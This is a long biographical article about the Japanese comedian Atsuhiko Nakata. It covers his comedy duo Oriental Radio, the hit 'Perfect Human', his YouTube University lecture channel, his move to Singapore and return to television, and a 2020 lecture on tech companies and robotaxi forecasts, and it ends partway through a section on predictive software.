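# Atsuhiko Nakata: from the comedy duo Oriental Radio to YouTube University

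## Oriental Radio and RADIO FISH: the comedy and music career

Atsuhiko Nakata (born 1982) is a Japanese comedian who became famous in the duo Oriental Radio and now runs YouTube University, one of the largest educational YouTube channels in Japan. The channel publishes lectures, many of which retell books, and is not an accredited university. Some lectures cover generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, sound or video on request), so a large general audience in Japan hears about the technology from a professional entertainer.

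### The duo and its training

Nakata comes from Takatsuki, in Osaka Prefecture, and studied economics at Keio University in Tokyo. As a student he worked part-time as an operator taking reports of car accidents. Shingo Fujimori, a student from Nagano Prefecture about six months younger, had the same job. Nakata chose comedy first, and Fujimori followed him. According to *Shingo Fujimori*, a profile on the Japanese music and culture site NiEW, they entered comedy school in 2004.

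The school belonged to Yoshimoto Kogyo, the large entertainment agency that later managed them. Yoshimoto founded it as New Star Creation (NSC) to find a new generation of performers as the "manzai boom" of 1980 to 1982 faded. Manzai is stand-up comedy for two, in which one partner, the boke, says absurd things and the other, the tsukkomi, corrects him. In Oriental Radio, Nakata was the boke and Fujimori the tsukkomi.

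*談話類型からみた現代漫才* (日高, 2022) draws on earlier comparisons of routines to describe regional styles of manzai. In the Osaka style, the laugh came from quick exchanges between the partners, while in the Tokyo style it came from a single barbed line by the fool. Television then blurred the difference. Yoshimoto moved into Tokyo after the boom, comedians from the Osaka region took over much of the variety schedule, and the duo Downtown, who arrived in earnest in 1989, influenced nearly all later comedians, wherever they were from. Nakata and Fujimori formed their duo in Tokyo, under an agency with roots in Osaka, when a young act was most likely to reach an audience through a few minutes on a television comedy show.

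### How "Buyūden" works

Oriental Radio got on television quickly, making its debut in April 2005 on a programme of the Tokyo broadcaster TBS. By 2006 the duo was famous for one routine, "Buyūden" (roughly "tales of heroism"). It is a rhythm act that uses a beat, a chant and a set of movements in place of the conversation in ordinary manzai.

The routine always opens with Fujimori asking "Atchan", Nakata's nickname, to do his usual thing. Nakata asks whether he wants to hear about his heroic deeds, and Fujimori begs him to tell them. Nakata announces the ten greatest legends of his life, and they begin with a shout of "Let's go!" Every joke then follows the same pattern. In an invented example, Nakata declares, on the beat, that he once stared down a goldfish, and Fujimori cries that this is amazing, because goldfish have no eyelids. Both then chant the title, breaking up its last syllable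 until it sounds like a drum fill ("buyū-den-den-de-den-den"), and the next legend begins.

In "Buyūden", Fujimori, the tsukkomi, admires Nakata instead of telling him that he is talking nonsense, as he would in ordinary manzai. His admiration lets the audience see how feeble the boast is, so the praise serves as the correction. Nakata never has to step out of character to defend himself or explain the joke, and can stay magnificent from start to finish.

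The routine probably brought fame so fast partly because of its timing. Nippon TV's *Enta no Kamisama* had started in April 2003 as a general variety show, and that October its producers turned it over to young comedians performing prepared material. It averaged ratings of about 15 per cent. By 2004 and 2005 the national newspapers were writing about a comedy boom. Programmes of this kind needed acts that made sense at once to viewers who had never seen the performers, and "Buyūden" suited them very well because viewers don't have to follow a story. If they miss one legend, another comes a few seconds later, and after two rounds they can join in the chant. Each joke stands alone, so the performers can also lengthen or shorten the routine without damaging it.

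The same features also limited the act. Once an audience knew the pattern, nearly the only new thing was the next boast, which added little. For a while that hardly mattered. The pair became Friday regulars on *Waratte Iitomo!*, Fuji TV's long-running lunchtime variety show, and released their first DVD in March 2008.

### The M-1 Grand Prix

The M-1 Grand Prix, like television fame, was a measure of a young duo's success. According to MANTANWEB's *M-1 Grand Prix* (2024), the contest began in 2001 for manzai acts that had been together for less than ten years. It stopped in 2010 and came back in 2015. The winners receive ten million yen, and a national network broadcasts the final live. For these reasons, 佐伯's student paper from Juntendo University, *M-1 グランプリから見る競技漫才の特性とお笑いの変化*, treats it as in effect the biggest comedy contest in Japan.

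Oriental Radio reached the semi-finals twice but never the final. Sources disagree about the date of the first run. NiEW places it in 2004, the year they entered the school, and says they did it with "Buyūden". Other accounts place it in 2005 and add that the agency did not let the pair enter the consolation round, in which beaten semi-finalists compete for a last place in the final. In 2004 they would have been trainees who had never appeared on television, whereas by 2005 they had already debuted. The date can't be settled without the contest's own lists of semi-finalists for both years. Either way, they were among the last few dozen acts within two years of starting at the school, in a field that included duos with several times their experience. They reached the semi-finals again in 2007, when they entered the consolation round and lost.

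The kind of act the duo performed may not explain their two defeats. "Buyūden", a chant with choreography, apparently got them through the early rounds against thousands of conventional acts, so the judges there can't have ruled it out on principle, and most semi-finalists lose whatever they perform. Still, M-1 rewards a fairly specific kind of performance. 佐伯 quotes Shinsuke Shimada, a former comedian, as saying that the way to fight in M-1 differs completely from manzai in a theatre or on ordinary television, and the duo Ogiyahagi, who said on their radio show in 2018 that the contest was turning into a new sport. People also disagree about what counts as manzai. 日高 notes that when the duo Magical Lovely won in 2020, people disputed whether their routine was manzai at all, and the same objection could be made to "Buyūden".

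### RADIO FISH and "Perfect Human"

The duo's second big success came from music. Comedians had been releasing funny songs in Japan for decades, but St. Michel (2016), in *Radiofish*, a short review of the group's hit, describes a newer form that emerged around 2000. These "rhythm jokes" were song-and-dance routines, different from both songs with silly lyrics and the earnest attempts at rock stardom that a few comedians had made in the late 1990s. For most of that time they were clearly jokes. By the mid-2010s the distinction had blurred, and some of the most popular songs in the country were fairly straight pop numbers performed by comedians.

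RADIO FISH belongs to that later phase. It brought together Nakata, Fujimori as the vocalist, and the established dancers FISHBOY, SHiN, Show-hey, Tsutomu and RIHITO. The group released its early songs only as downloads. "Perfect Human", the song that most people in Japan remember, came out on 23 December 2015 and was the group's sixth digital single, according to RemyWiki's *PERFECT HUMAN*, a page on a fan-run wiki about music games. The group had therefore already released five songs that year, including "Star", "Tonight" and "Paradise".

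On stage, Fujimori performs the verses over a heavy electronic dance track while the dancers move around him, building up to the arrival of someone with superhuman gifts. Nakata has very little to do until the chorus, when he takes the centre, tilts his head to one side and declares in English that he is a perfect human. The others chant his surname one syllable at a time, and another line of the chorus is about believing in a new god. The performers play all of this straight. The track is competent dance music and the dancers are very good. Almost all of the humour comes from the contrast between this elaborate performance and the man it praises, a comedian in his thirties whom the audience has known for ten years.

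"Perfect Human" is a bigger-budget version of "Buyūden". Fujimori again praises Nakata, who accepts it as his due. The main change is that Nakata had to supply ten boasts in the earlier act, each with its own small absurdity, while "Perfect Human" has really only one, with nothing to support it.

This song also became a hit through television comedy, taking off after the group performed it on *Engei Grand Slam*, a Fuji TV comedy special. It reached No. 3 on the Billboard Japan Hot 100 and No. 1 on the Japanese iTunes chart, and its video has passed 71 million views on YouTube. St. Michel found it everywhere in 2016: on television, as walk-up music for baseball players, and as a gag at weddings. All three uses suit a song that is entirely about glorifying whoever is standing in the middle. An album with the same title followed on 26 May 2016 and was, according to RemyWiki, the group's first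 CD. At the end of that year RADIO FISH performed "Perfect Human" on *Kōhaku Uta Gassen*, the public broadcaster NHK's annual New Year's Eve song contest. An appearance there is a mark of mainstream success for a musician and unusual for a comedy duo.

### What the acts may have taught him

By the time he turned to lecturing, Nakata had spent more than a decade on material built from short units, a refrain and a character who never doubts himself. That experience may have helped him keep strangers watching while he talked through a book. A refrain helps listeners keep their place and lets those who have drifted off rejoin. An exaggerated persona like "Atchan" makes confidence entertaining, even when the speaker is no expert in the subject.

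This is an interpretation, and one part of it is weak, because neither act taught him to hold an audience alone. In both, Fujimori stood beside him and showed people how to react to him. A lecturer without a partner has to give those cues himself or do without them. Nakata also does not describe the routines as an apprenticeship. In a mock-abusive note about himself, written for a television programme and reproduced in デイリースポーツ's *オリラジ中田、散々テレビの悪口言っておいて…「恥知らずと言われてもしょうがない、悪口言ったしね」* (2026), he presents them merely as how a man with no contest record in manzai or sketch comedy scraped a living.

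## How YouTube University works and how it grew

Before he lectured on YouTube, Nakata appeared repeatedly in the 2010s on *Shikujiri Sensei*, a TV Asahi programme in which celebrities teach a class about their own failures. His lessons there on historical figures made him known as an explainer as well as a comedian. The other entertainers who made up the class gasped and laughed at the right moments, a role similar to the one Fujimori had played for "Atchan", but Nakata had no class on YouTube.

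Nakata opened the account on 6 February 2018, according to *中田敦彦のYouTube大学* (2025), a statistics page from the video analytics company vidIQ. *Nakata Atsuhiko YouTube Daigaku*, part of Jiten's catalogue for people learning Japanese, dates the lecture series from 19 April 2019.

The new format avoided the shortage of fresh material that had limited "Buyūden". A book lecture also has a fixed form, but each book supplies new material, and Japanese publishers release roughly 70,000 titles a year. Lectures are also cheap to produce because they need only a whiteboard and one speaker. They don't require dancers or a broadcaster, which probably mattered to a comedian whose two big hits had both depended on television.

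### From a book to a numbered lecture

An episode begins with the choice of a book, or sometimes a theme that a book covers. In his first year Nakata lectured a good deal on history, literature and politics, and later he moved heavily into advice. One run of 25 videos in Jiten's catalogue, from around the end of 2020, includes sixteen lecture parts on nine subjects. Seven of the subjects are how to ask good questions, how to get on with people, how to praise and scold children, good manners, Buddhist ways of not reacting to things, and two ways to free up time in a busy life. The other two are for people who consider themselves highly sensitive. The remaining nine videos are talk-show instalments, behind-the-scenes films, an anniversary special and announcements about the duo.

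Nakata then reduces the book to an outline, which he writes on the whiteboard before filming. In the video he names the book and stands beside the board to explain the outline, pointing to each heading as he reaches it. He acts out conversations and plays Fujimori's part himself, asking the questions a puzzled viewer might ask and then answering them.

He also talks noticeably faster than the 300 or so characters a minute that announcers in Japan traditionally aim for. Jiten counts 7.5 million characters of Japanese in 366 hours of speech, or about 340 a minute, and its own estimate of his speed is higher, at 386. The catalogue includes his guests, so neither figure is exactly his.

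Nakata's method has been copied by Ichirō Furutachi, a veteran announcer who made his name with live wrestling commentary and was speaking for a living before Nakata was born. The two appeared on a Fuji TV quiz show in October 2026. オリコンニュース's *古舘伊知郎、中田敦彦との“関係”に言及「距離をおけばいい人」 藤森は相方のYouTubeにツッコミ「人をバンバン、バンバン攻撃してね」* (2026) reported that Furutachi said Nakata had taught him the ABC of YouTube and that he followed Nakata's "choreography" on his own channel. He may have been overstating his debt to Nakata, since people on variety shows are generous to each other.

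Nakata's lecture on *Essentialism*, a 2014 book by the British business writer Greg McKeown, shows how a book becomes an episode. McKeown argues that capable people fail because they agree to too much, and that they should find the few things that matter, refuse the rest and arrange their lives to get those few done. The book suits a lecturer well because it has one thesis and many anecdotes, and a speaker can drop half of them without losing the thesis.

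Nakata covered McKeown's book in two videos. The first runs just under 30 minutes and has a title aimed at "people who are too busy". The second runs nearly 34 minutes, and its title offers brave refusal as the way to deal with the "99%" of things that are a waste. Judging by the titles, the first video covers the problem and the second the remedy. Each title starts with the book's name and a circled number in heavy brackets, followed by a catchy line and the book's English title. People looking for the book can therefore find the videos by name, while the catchy line can draw in those who have never heard of McKeown.

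The two halves of the lecture contain about 8,000 words, or around 20,000 characters at the channel's usual rate. A popular one-volume history of Japan in the same catalogue has 154,000 characters. A lecture of this kind is therefore perhaps an eighth as long as an ordinary general book, and Nakata uses some of that length for jokes and his own examples.

All sixteen lecture parts in that stretch of the catalogue last between 24 and 34 minutes, with an average of 29, so a viewer can finish one over lunch. Splitting a book in two also gives Nakata two uploads from one round of reading, each with its own title and its own chance of being recommended by YouTube.

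### Subscribers, views and output

The channel grew fastest at the start. It passed one million subscribers in the autumn of 2019, about half a year after the first lecture, and had around two million by the spring of 2020. Jiten lists a special for the three-millionth subscriber near videos about the duo's departure from Yoshimoto at the end of 2020, so the channel probably reached three million around then. By 13 March 2025, vidIQ listed it at 5.47 million.

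The channel's growth has slowed. It gained about 150,000 subscribers a month from April 2019 to the end of 2020, then about 50,000 a month over the next four years or so. In the thirty days before vidIQ's count, it gained only about 10,000.

The channel gained its first million subscribers before the pandemic, so the pandemic can't have started its growth, though it may have helped. In April 2020, with schools closed, YouTube (2020) opened a section in Japan for learning videos. The announcement gave two example channels, one offering school lessons and the other teaching university mathematics and physics in the style of a cram school. Nakata's lectures don't follow a syllabus or prepare viewers for exams, so they were competing for a different audience, adults with a spare half-hour. In its rankings for the following year, YouTube (2021) again called learning a popular genre, though it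 counted fitness, cookery and make-up as learning, as well as English lessons. Nakata is not among the learning channels in that year's top tens, which fits the slower growth after 2020.

Views are a better measure of an old channel's current audience than subscriber numbers, which still include people who stopped watching years ago. From mid-February to early March 2025, people watched the channel's videos about 360,000 times a day, compared with an average of about 540,000 a day since April 2019. The audience had shrunk from its peak but was still very large for someone explaining books.

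vidIQ also tracks a second channel, NAKATA ATSUHIKO TALKS, which he opened on 25 March 2018, a few weeks after the first. There he mostly just talks, without a book as the basis, so its videos are a better guide to what he himself thinks.

| | YouTube University | NAKATA ATSUHIKO TALKS |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the figures | 13 March 2025 | 7 August 2025 |
| Subscribers | 5.47 million | 726,000 |
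| Total views | 1.10 billion | 112 million |
| Videos | 748 | 749 |
| Average length | 86 minutes | 21 minutes |

The main channel has about ten times the views of the other, with nearly the same number of videos. Nakata's name alone evidently attracts an audience, but he attracts a much larger one when he covers a book or a subject.

The 86-minute average in the table comes from vidIQ, but Jiten gives 34 minutes for the same channel (its total hours of speech divided by its number of videos gives about 41). The two averages can't both cover everything Nakata has uploaded, because the 207 videos that vidIQ counts and Jiten lacks would then have to last about three and a half hours each. vidIQ probably averages only recent uploads. If so, the difference reflects a real change in video length, since Nakata used to split a book into half-hour parts and later published it as one long video.

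He also uploaded less often. The channel's 748 videos average more than two a week since April 2019, but vidIQ put the rate in early 2025 at 0.75 a week. At 86 minutes each, that is about 65 minutes of new material a week. The two *Essentialism* videos together are almost exactly that long, so he was still producing roughly one old-style lecture a week.

Jiten's count is lower, at 541 videos against 748, probably for several reasons. Its list starts with the lectures, so it omits older videos, and Jiten can only measure videos that have a usable transcript. The list also seems to have gaps. For example, the entries from the end of 2020 include the second part of the lecture on manners but not the first.

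The main channel's total views fell by 41 million on 15 February 2025, by almost 10 million two days later, and by 11 million on 13 March. Nakata may have caused these drops by hiding videos, since a channel's public total can fall when its owner deletes videos or makes them private. The channel's videos average about 1.5 million views each, so removing about forty typical videos would account for all three drops. But YouTube also revises its own view counts, and the totals don't show which videos, if any, were removed, or why.

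Nearly the reverse happened on the second channel. In mid-July 2025 it was getting about 2,000 views a day, very few for a channel with more than 700,000 subscribers. On 30 July its total view count jumped by 97 million. A channel of that size doesn't get that many new views in a day, so a large stock of old videos had probably become public again. If Nakata hides and restores videos in bulk like this, any count of them is accurate only for the day it was made.

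### Errors, single books and confidence

People who know the subjects have complained of factual mistakes in the lectures, and the method leaves several places for mistakes to get in.

Cutting a book down to a lecture can mislead viewers even if every sentence in the lecture comes from the book. A history book may tell the famous story of a battle and then spend a page on why historians doubt it. A lecturer who has to cut seven pages in eight will be tempted to keep the story and drop the doubts, because people will remember the story.

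Because Nakata relies on one book at a time, even an accurate summary can spread an author's errors, or views that most specialists reject, to a far larger audience. His lectures can also repeat a publisher's marketing. The "99%" in the title of the *Essentialism* lecture echoes the slogan that the Japanese publisher used to sell the translation, and is not a measured figure.

His delivery makes both problems harder to notice. Qualifications don't suit his stage persona, and they slow a speaker down. He speaks at more than 300 characters a minute, and at that speed a phrase such as "the author thinks" is easy to leave out. Viewers then lose track of whether a claim comes from the book, the specialists it relies on, or Nakata himself. He names his source, so anyone can check his claims, but that means reading the book, and many people watch because they don't intend to read it.

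Correcting a published video is also awkward on YouTube. A channel owner can cut a passage out but can't upload a new version to the same address. Nakata can add a note below the video, record another one or take the original down, but none of these reaches people who have already watched it.

None of this shows how often the lectures are wrong. The channel has more than 700 videos, and the handful of corrected mistakes isn't a representative sample, since people report the lectures that annoyed them. Measuring the error rate would require comparing a sample of lectures with the books they are based on, and those books with the specialist literature. This would also separate Nakata's own mistakes from those he repeated from the books.

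Fujimori made a different complaint on the quiz show with Furutachi. According to オリコンニュース, he called his partner's YouTube work worthless and said that Nakata kept attacking people even though he had told him to stop. Fujimori was playing his role as the tsukkomi, and the studio took it as a joke. But Nakata does also use YouTube to argue with people, which the lecture format hides.

The best argument for the lectures is the size of their audience. In Japan a business book that sells 100,000 copies is a hit, and the average YouTube University video has about fifteen times that many views. Someone who watches both parts of a lecture counts twice, though, and someone who gives up early may still count. Even if the true audience is far smaller than the view count, Nakata brings a book's main idea to many more people than the book reaches, and most of them probably wouldn't have read a book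 otherwise.

Some viewers go on to read the book. Japanese publishers advertise titles as having featured on the channel, which they probably wouldn't do if they thought Nakata's summaries replaced sales. The advertising is evidence of what publishers believe, but sales figures from before and after a lecture would be much better evidence. It also covers only books he recommends, and a viewer who buys one gets more of the same author's argument, including any mistakes.

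The errors matter more in some subjects than in others. A loose retelling of *Essentialism* does little harm, because viewers can test the advice by refusing a few invitations and seeing whether their lives improve. They can't test a lecture on the Middle East or the origins of a religion this way, so they may believe a confidently stated mistake for years.

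## Leaving the agency, moving to Singapore and returning to television

Nakata withdrew from television over several years. He was already putting most of his effort into YouTube when he left his agency, and he moved out of Japan a few months later.

### Leaving Yoshimoto

On 28 December 2020, Oriental Radio announced on YouTube that they would leave Yoshimoto Kogyo at the end of the month. They left at their own request and presented the move as a step towards independence, but stayed together as a duo.

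Besides finding bookings for comedians, Yoshimoto runs theatres, makes programmes with broadcasters and helps organise the M-1 Grand Prix. Comedians who leave lose the people who put them forward for parts, but they no longer answer to an employer for what they say about colleagues. Nakata had less to lose than most because his YouTube channel already had about three million subscribers and didn't depend on a broadcaster.

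He had also clashed with the agency over what he could say. In 2017 he used his blog to criticise Hitoshi Matsumoto, one half of Downtown and the agency's biggest star. He then said on the radio that the agency had told him to apologise and that he had refused.

Nakata gave a less flattering account of why he turned away from television on a TV Asahi programme on 12 October 2026. According to デイリースポーツ, he said he had been sulking because he wasn't having the success he had imagined. He wanted to be an MC, the host of a variety show, but it didn't look as if anyone would let him, so he went to YouTube to do what he wanted.

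Nakata gave this account years later, to a television industry he was trying to rejoin, and it explains his move to YouTube better than it explains his break with Yoshimoto. It does fit what he was doing at the time. The duo had hosted programmes in their first years of fame, but none lasted. Around the time he left the agency, Nakata was co-hosting *Win Win Wiiin*, a studio talk show on his own channel, with Hiroyuki Miyasako, a comedian whom Yoshimoto had dropped in 2019.

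### Five years in Singapore

Nakata moved to Singapore in 2021. He explained why on Nippon TV's *Shabekuri 007* on 10 August 2026, in an episode about how to learn English. According to 日刊ゲンダイ's *中田敦彦「英語教育のため」シンガポール移住を主張も5年で日本帰国…YouTube大学“立花孝志騒動”との関係* (2026), he said that he had got as far as Keio University and still couldn't speak the language. He had concluded that passing entrance exams and speaking English were completely different things, and that the only answer was to live abroad.

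Many people in Japan suspected that he had moved to pay less tax. 日刊ゲンダイ, a Tokyo tabloid, quoted an unnamed person at a study-abroad agency who found Singapore an odd choice if the only aim was to learn English, because the local accent is strong and places such as Malaysia are cheaper. The same person pointed out that Singapore has a lower top rate of income tax than Japan, no inheritance or gift tax and, in principle, no tax on capital gains. When Nakata moved, the top rate of income tax was 22 per cent in Singapore and about 55 per cent in Japan, including local tax.

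A successful YouTuber would therefore have saved a lot of money by moving. That makes the suspicion reasonable, but it doesn't prove his motive, and he may well have wanted both the English and the lower tax.

Singapore was also practical for Nakata because it is only one hour behind Japan, where his audience was, so he could publish in the Japanese evening without working at night. The lectures were simple enough to film at home, but working with Fujimori or with guests was harder from a distance. In 2021 he experimented with lecturing as an animated avatar instead of showing his face, but he soon gave that up.

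Nakata did not disappear from Japanese television completely. TBS chose him to host its year-end news special, *Hōdō no Hi*, in December 2024, well before he moved back to Japan. The choice was controversial because of a video he had made about that autumn's election for governor of Hyōgo Prefecture.

### The video about Hitoshi Matsumoto

Nakata published his best-known attack on the comedy industry from Singapore, in a video about the power of contest judges, framed as a proposal to Matsumoto. FRIDAY DIGITAL's *Atsuhiko Nakata, “Ori-Raji,” the reason why he “softly refused” Hitoshi Matsumoto’s offer* dates the video to 29 June, but this must be a slip for 29 May 2023, because the same article reports that he responded to the uproar on 8 June, after about ten days of silence.

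Nine days before the video, Fuji TV had broadcast the first final of *The Second*, a contest for manzai duos too experienced to enter M-1. Matsumoto was its "ambassador". He was already a judge at M-1 and at King of Comedy, the main contest for sketch comedy, and he fronted two other well-known comedy competitions and showcases on Fuji TV. Nakata complained that Matsumoto had become the face of every contest.

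His argument depends on the influence that contest judges have over who gets work. A good result at M-1 can turn an unknown duo into television regulars within weeks. If the same man judges or presents most of the contests, a comedian whose style he dislikes has few other ways to advance. Younger comedians also have a strong reason not to criticise someone who may soon judge them. Nakata therefore asked Matsumoto to give up some of his judging posts.

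Matsumoto had less formal power than this suggests. At M-1 he was one of seven judges, who each scored acts out of 100, and at *The Second* he had no vote, because an audience of 100 did the scoring. The broadcasters had invited him, so Nakata could have addressed his proposal to them. Many contestants also wanted Matsumoto there, because his approval mattered more to them than almost anyone else's.

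But one judge out of seven can still change the result. The three acts with the most points at M-1 perform again for the title, and in 2019 only two points out of 700 separated third from fourth. Judges' remarks are also broadcast live to millions of viewers, and Matsumoto's carried more weight than his colleagues'. Contestants wanted him on the panel because of his prestige, which was also what worried Nakata.

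Matsumoto replied on Twitter that the two of them could talk alone and that he was waiting to hear from Nakata. Soshina, of the duo Shimofuri Myōjō, whom Nakata had named in the video, objected publicly. In his response on 8 June, Nakata politely declined Matsumoto's offer to meet. Junior and senior comedians in Japan normally settle quarrels by talking privately, but doing so here would have taken a question about the whole industry out of public view and left it to two people of very unequal power.

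Nakata's critics could easily reply that Oriental Radio had never reached an M-1 final. He conceded the point in October 2026, when he said he had a complex about his lack of contest results. Resentment may explain why he made the video, but his argument about the judges would be no stronger or weaker coming from a former champion.

The proposal had no visible effect. Matsumoto was back on the M-1 panel that December. He stopped appearing on television in January 2024, for reasons unrelated to Nakata, and M-1 went ahead without him that year with nine judges and more than 10,000 entries, the most in its history. It is hard to tell whether his absence gave unusual acts a better chance, because the size of the panel changed in the same year.

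### The return to Japan

Nakata's return became public on 5 July 2026, when his wife, the television personality Moe Fukuda, announced it on Instagram. 日刊ゲンダイ's *オリラジ中田敦彦がシンガポール移住から本帰国で物議…松本人志"不在"のテレビ界復帰の目論見とYouTuberとしての評価* (2026) reported the post two days later. The post described a move that had already happened, so the family may have arrived slightly earlier. The same newspaper later gave July as the month of his return.

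Angry online comments selected by 日刊ゲンダイ accused him of avoiding Japanese tax while his income was high and coming back to use public services once it fell. In Taiwan, 娛樂星聞's *明星夫妻搬回日本！結束5年新加坡生活 網暴怒「去避稅再回來白嫖」* (2026) put the accusation of freeloading in its headline. A few posts chosen by entertainment editors are poor evidence of public opinion, and nobody has shown that he returned because his income fell.

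Nakata's defenders included the comedy critic ラリー遠田, who wrote *｢節税目的｣｢移住失敗｣のズレた批判､シンガポールから帰国の中田敦彦夫妻が掴んだ"実験の成果"* (2026) for the business site Toyo Keizai Online. He thought the two common criticisms, that Nakata had moved for tax reasons and that the move had failed, missed the point. He treated the years abroad as an experiment that had produced results.

The headline in 日刊ゲンダイ hinted at another motive, that Nakata hoped to return to television while Matsumoto was away. The timing gives this little support, because Matsumoto had already been off the air for two and a half years and Nakata could have come back much sooner.

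### Back on television

*Shabekuri 007* came about five weeks after the announcement. On 28 August Nakata appeared live on Fuji TV's *Poka Poka*, where guests confirm or deny other people's guesses about them. Yūki Iwai, of the duo Haraichi, guessed that Nakata weighed up profit and loss so much that he could no longer make real friends. As デイリースポーツ reported, Nakata denied it and named two friends, the television personality Terry Itō and the announcer Ichirō Furutachi. Neither was a comedian of his own generation. He said he ate with them, visited their homes and talked about life with them, and joked that everyone he got on with had turned out to be in their seventies.

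He gave his fullest explanation on 12 October, on TV Asahi's *Mimi no Ana Kappojitte Kike!* (roughly "Clean Out Your Ears and Listen!"). In the mock-abusive note he wrote for the programme, he called himself shameless for insulting television from abroad as a YouTuber and then coming home and trying to appear on it.

デイリースポーツ reported that when the others on the programme pressed him on this, he accepted that people could call him shameless because he had said plenty of bad things about television. He knew comedians and television staff had strong feelings about him, but he still hoped to find an arrangement that suited both sides. He said he believed he could, though he did not know why.

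Nakata said his age had changed his mind. He had survived on YouTube and Fujimori was doing well without him, and that had seemed fine. Then he began to wonder how many more years he would be performing, and found he wanted to go on television with his partner again.

The confession is a little hard to judge in this setting, because Nakata knew from *Shikujiri Sensei* how much audiences like this kind of candour. But he admitted more than he needed to. He could have talked about missing Fujimori without saying that he had sulked, and people may now reread his earlier criticism of television as disappointment.

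He got his wish within a week. He and Fujimori appeared together on Nippon TV's *Golden SixTONES* on 18 October and on Fuji TV's quiz show *Nepleague* on 26 October, about sixteen years after his last appearance on the quiz show. 日刊ゲンダイ reported that the *Golden SixTONES* appearance upset some viewers. SixTONES is a boy band from the agency once called Johnny's, whose founder sexually abused boys in its care. Nakata had criticised the agency harshly, and some of the agency's fans did not want to see him as a guest of one of its groups.

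On *Nepleague*, Nakata captained a team against one led by Furutachi. In a preview released on 19 October, Furutachi told Nakata he was very annoyed that a man who had turned his back on television was suddenly appearing all over it. 日刊ゲンダイ took the remark as reflecting public feeling. The remark was at least partly banter, since Nakata had named Furutachi as a close friend in August.

Fujimori made his complaint about the channel's attacks on people in the same episode. オリコンニュース reported that Furutachi then defended Nakata as a nice man if you kept your distance, as Furutachi himself did, and that Fujimori agreed his own trouble was being too close. The complaint helped the duo by raising the objection that many viewers and colleagues probably had and letting everyone laugh at it and move on.

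These appearances gave Nakata the reunion he had asked for, but he was a guest or team captain on other people's programmes, which was not the job he had originally wanted. The invitations a celebrity receives soon after coming home can also stop once the novelty wears off.

None of the reports on his return mentions a change in YouTube University's subjects or how often he publishes. He could make the lectures as easily in Tokyo as in Singapore. He may find it harder to keep talking about the industry, because he now wants work from the broadcasters and comedians he used to criticise and might meet them in a studio.

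## How generative AI became a subject of the channel

YouTube University had been publishing lectures for more than three years when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By late 2020, Nakata had already covered technology, partly through lectures on companies such as Netflix and Amazon.

The channel's figures don't show how quickly he took up generative AI afterwards. vidIQ's YouTube statistics count the videos up to March 2025 but give no titles. None of the 25 titles Jiten lists from around the end of 2020 is about AI, but those videos came out about two years before ChatGPT. At Nakata's early-2025 pace of about 39 videos a year, four lectures on AI would have been about a tenth of his annual output.

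A lecture from late 2020 is a better guide to where he started, because it shows how he presented this kind of technology two years before ChatGPT. It does not show what he has told viewers about chatbots since.

### The companies of 2025

In *【2025年を制覇する企業①】GAFAだけじゃない…世界最先端11社(The Companies Set to Dominate in 2025)*, Nakata presented a book by the venture capital investor Yasumasa Yamamoto, who had picked eleven companies that would dominate 2025. The video is the first of two parts and runs nearly 37 minutes.

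Nakata opens by promising that people who know what will happen in the next five years have nothing to fear, and he compares such knowledge to a cheat in a game. But his own example suggests that the future is hard to predict, since he says that in 2015 he had no idea he would become a YouTuber.

He then explains why an investor is worth listening to. Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple are well known, but they keep their lead partly by buying younger companies, as Google did with YouTube and Facebook with Instagram. Venture capitalists make their living by spotting such companies early. Yamamoto adds Netflix and Microsoft to the four, and then five companies that Nakata expects few Japanese viewers to know well: Tesla, Impossible Foods (meat substitutes), Robinhood (share trading by phone), CrowdStrike (computer security) and Shopify (software for online shops).

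The English subtitles on Amara, a subtitling site, never use the term AI, though much of what Nakata describes depends on it, including self-driving cars and software that learns from what people buy, watch and search for. Someone probably made the subtitles from a Korean version, because they give some sums in Korean won as well as yen. They also contain obvious errors, such as Tesla's sales in Japan being poor in one line and immense in the next. Nakata's exact words are therefore uncertain in places, but his argument is easy to follow.

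### A taxi cheaper than the subway

The lecture's boldest forecast is that robotaxis will eventually cost less than the subway and many people will switch to them. Nakata notes that most of the fare in a ride-hailing service such as Uber pays for the driver's labour, so fares will fall when cars drive themselves. Passengers will call and pay for the car through an app. He also gives a reason specific to 2020, that people would rather not sit near a stranger during the pandemic.

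The argument fails when it compares driverless taxis with the subway. Removing the driver makes a taxi cheaper than other taxis, but a subway train already spreads one driver's wages over hundreds of passengers. A ten-kilometre taxi ride in Tokyo costs about 4,000 yen, and Japanese taxi firms spend roughly 70 per cent of their revenue on labour, so the ride would still cost about 1,200 yen without any labour, against a little over 200 yen by subway. The operator would also have to pay for sensors, cleaning and staff to help cars that get stuck. Only a very short trip, or a car full of people sharing the fare, would have much chance of being cheaper than the train.

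He also says that passengers in a ride-hailing car don't know who sat there before them, but this reason is even weaker, because they wouldn't know that in a robotaxi either.

A viewer also can't tell whether the price comparison with the subway came from Yamamoto or from Nakata. Nakata cites the book for the claim that Tesla wants to offer robotaxis, but then says without attribution that the cheaper taxi will become reality. Soon afterwards he says that he himself expects robotaxis to replace ride-hailing. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made much the same promise about price to investors in 2022, so the forecast was not eccentric.

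Robotaxis did arrive by 2025. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. Tesla began a small service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat. Waymo's cars in Tokyo still had people at the wheel.

The price forecast failed. In *12 Predictions for 2026*, the American investor Tomasz Tunguz wrote that Waymo rides cost 31 per cent more than Uber on average. At that rate, a $15 Uber trip would cost nearly $20 by Waymo, while a subway ride in New York costs about $3. Tunguz gave the average in passing, on a blog, and it does not cover prices in late 2026. But even if Waymo had halved its fares since then, the trip would still cost about three times as much as the subway.

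Nakata was more accurate about why people might want a car without a driver. Tunguz reported that demand for Waymo kept growing despite the higher price, and attributed this to safety and reliability. Nakata gave a different reason, but both men expected passengers to see the missing driver as an advantage. Nakata was wrong to think that robotaxis would have to be cheap to succeed.

The lecture mentions drivers only as a cost. Nakata says railway companies would be in serious trouble if Musk's other transport ideas worked, such as trains running through airless tubes at 1,000 kilometres an hour. He expects countries to accept that harm if the new transport made their economies more productive. He doesn't discuss what people who drive for a living would do instead. The choice of book partly explains this omission, since an investor mainly wants to know which companies will grow.

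### Software that knows what people want

The other AI in the lecture is software that predicts people's choices from records of their behaviour. Nakata explains it through short scenes. In one, Google stops someone from searching and recommends a restaurant before they can type anything, because its records show that they look for restaurants every Sunday and like Ginza.

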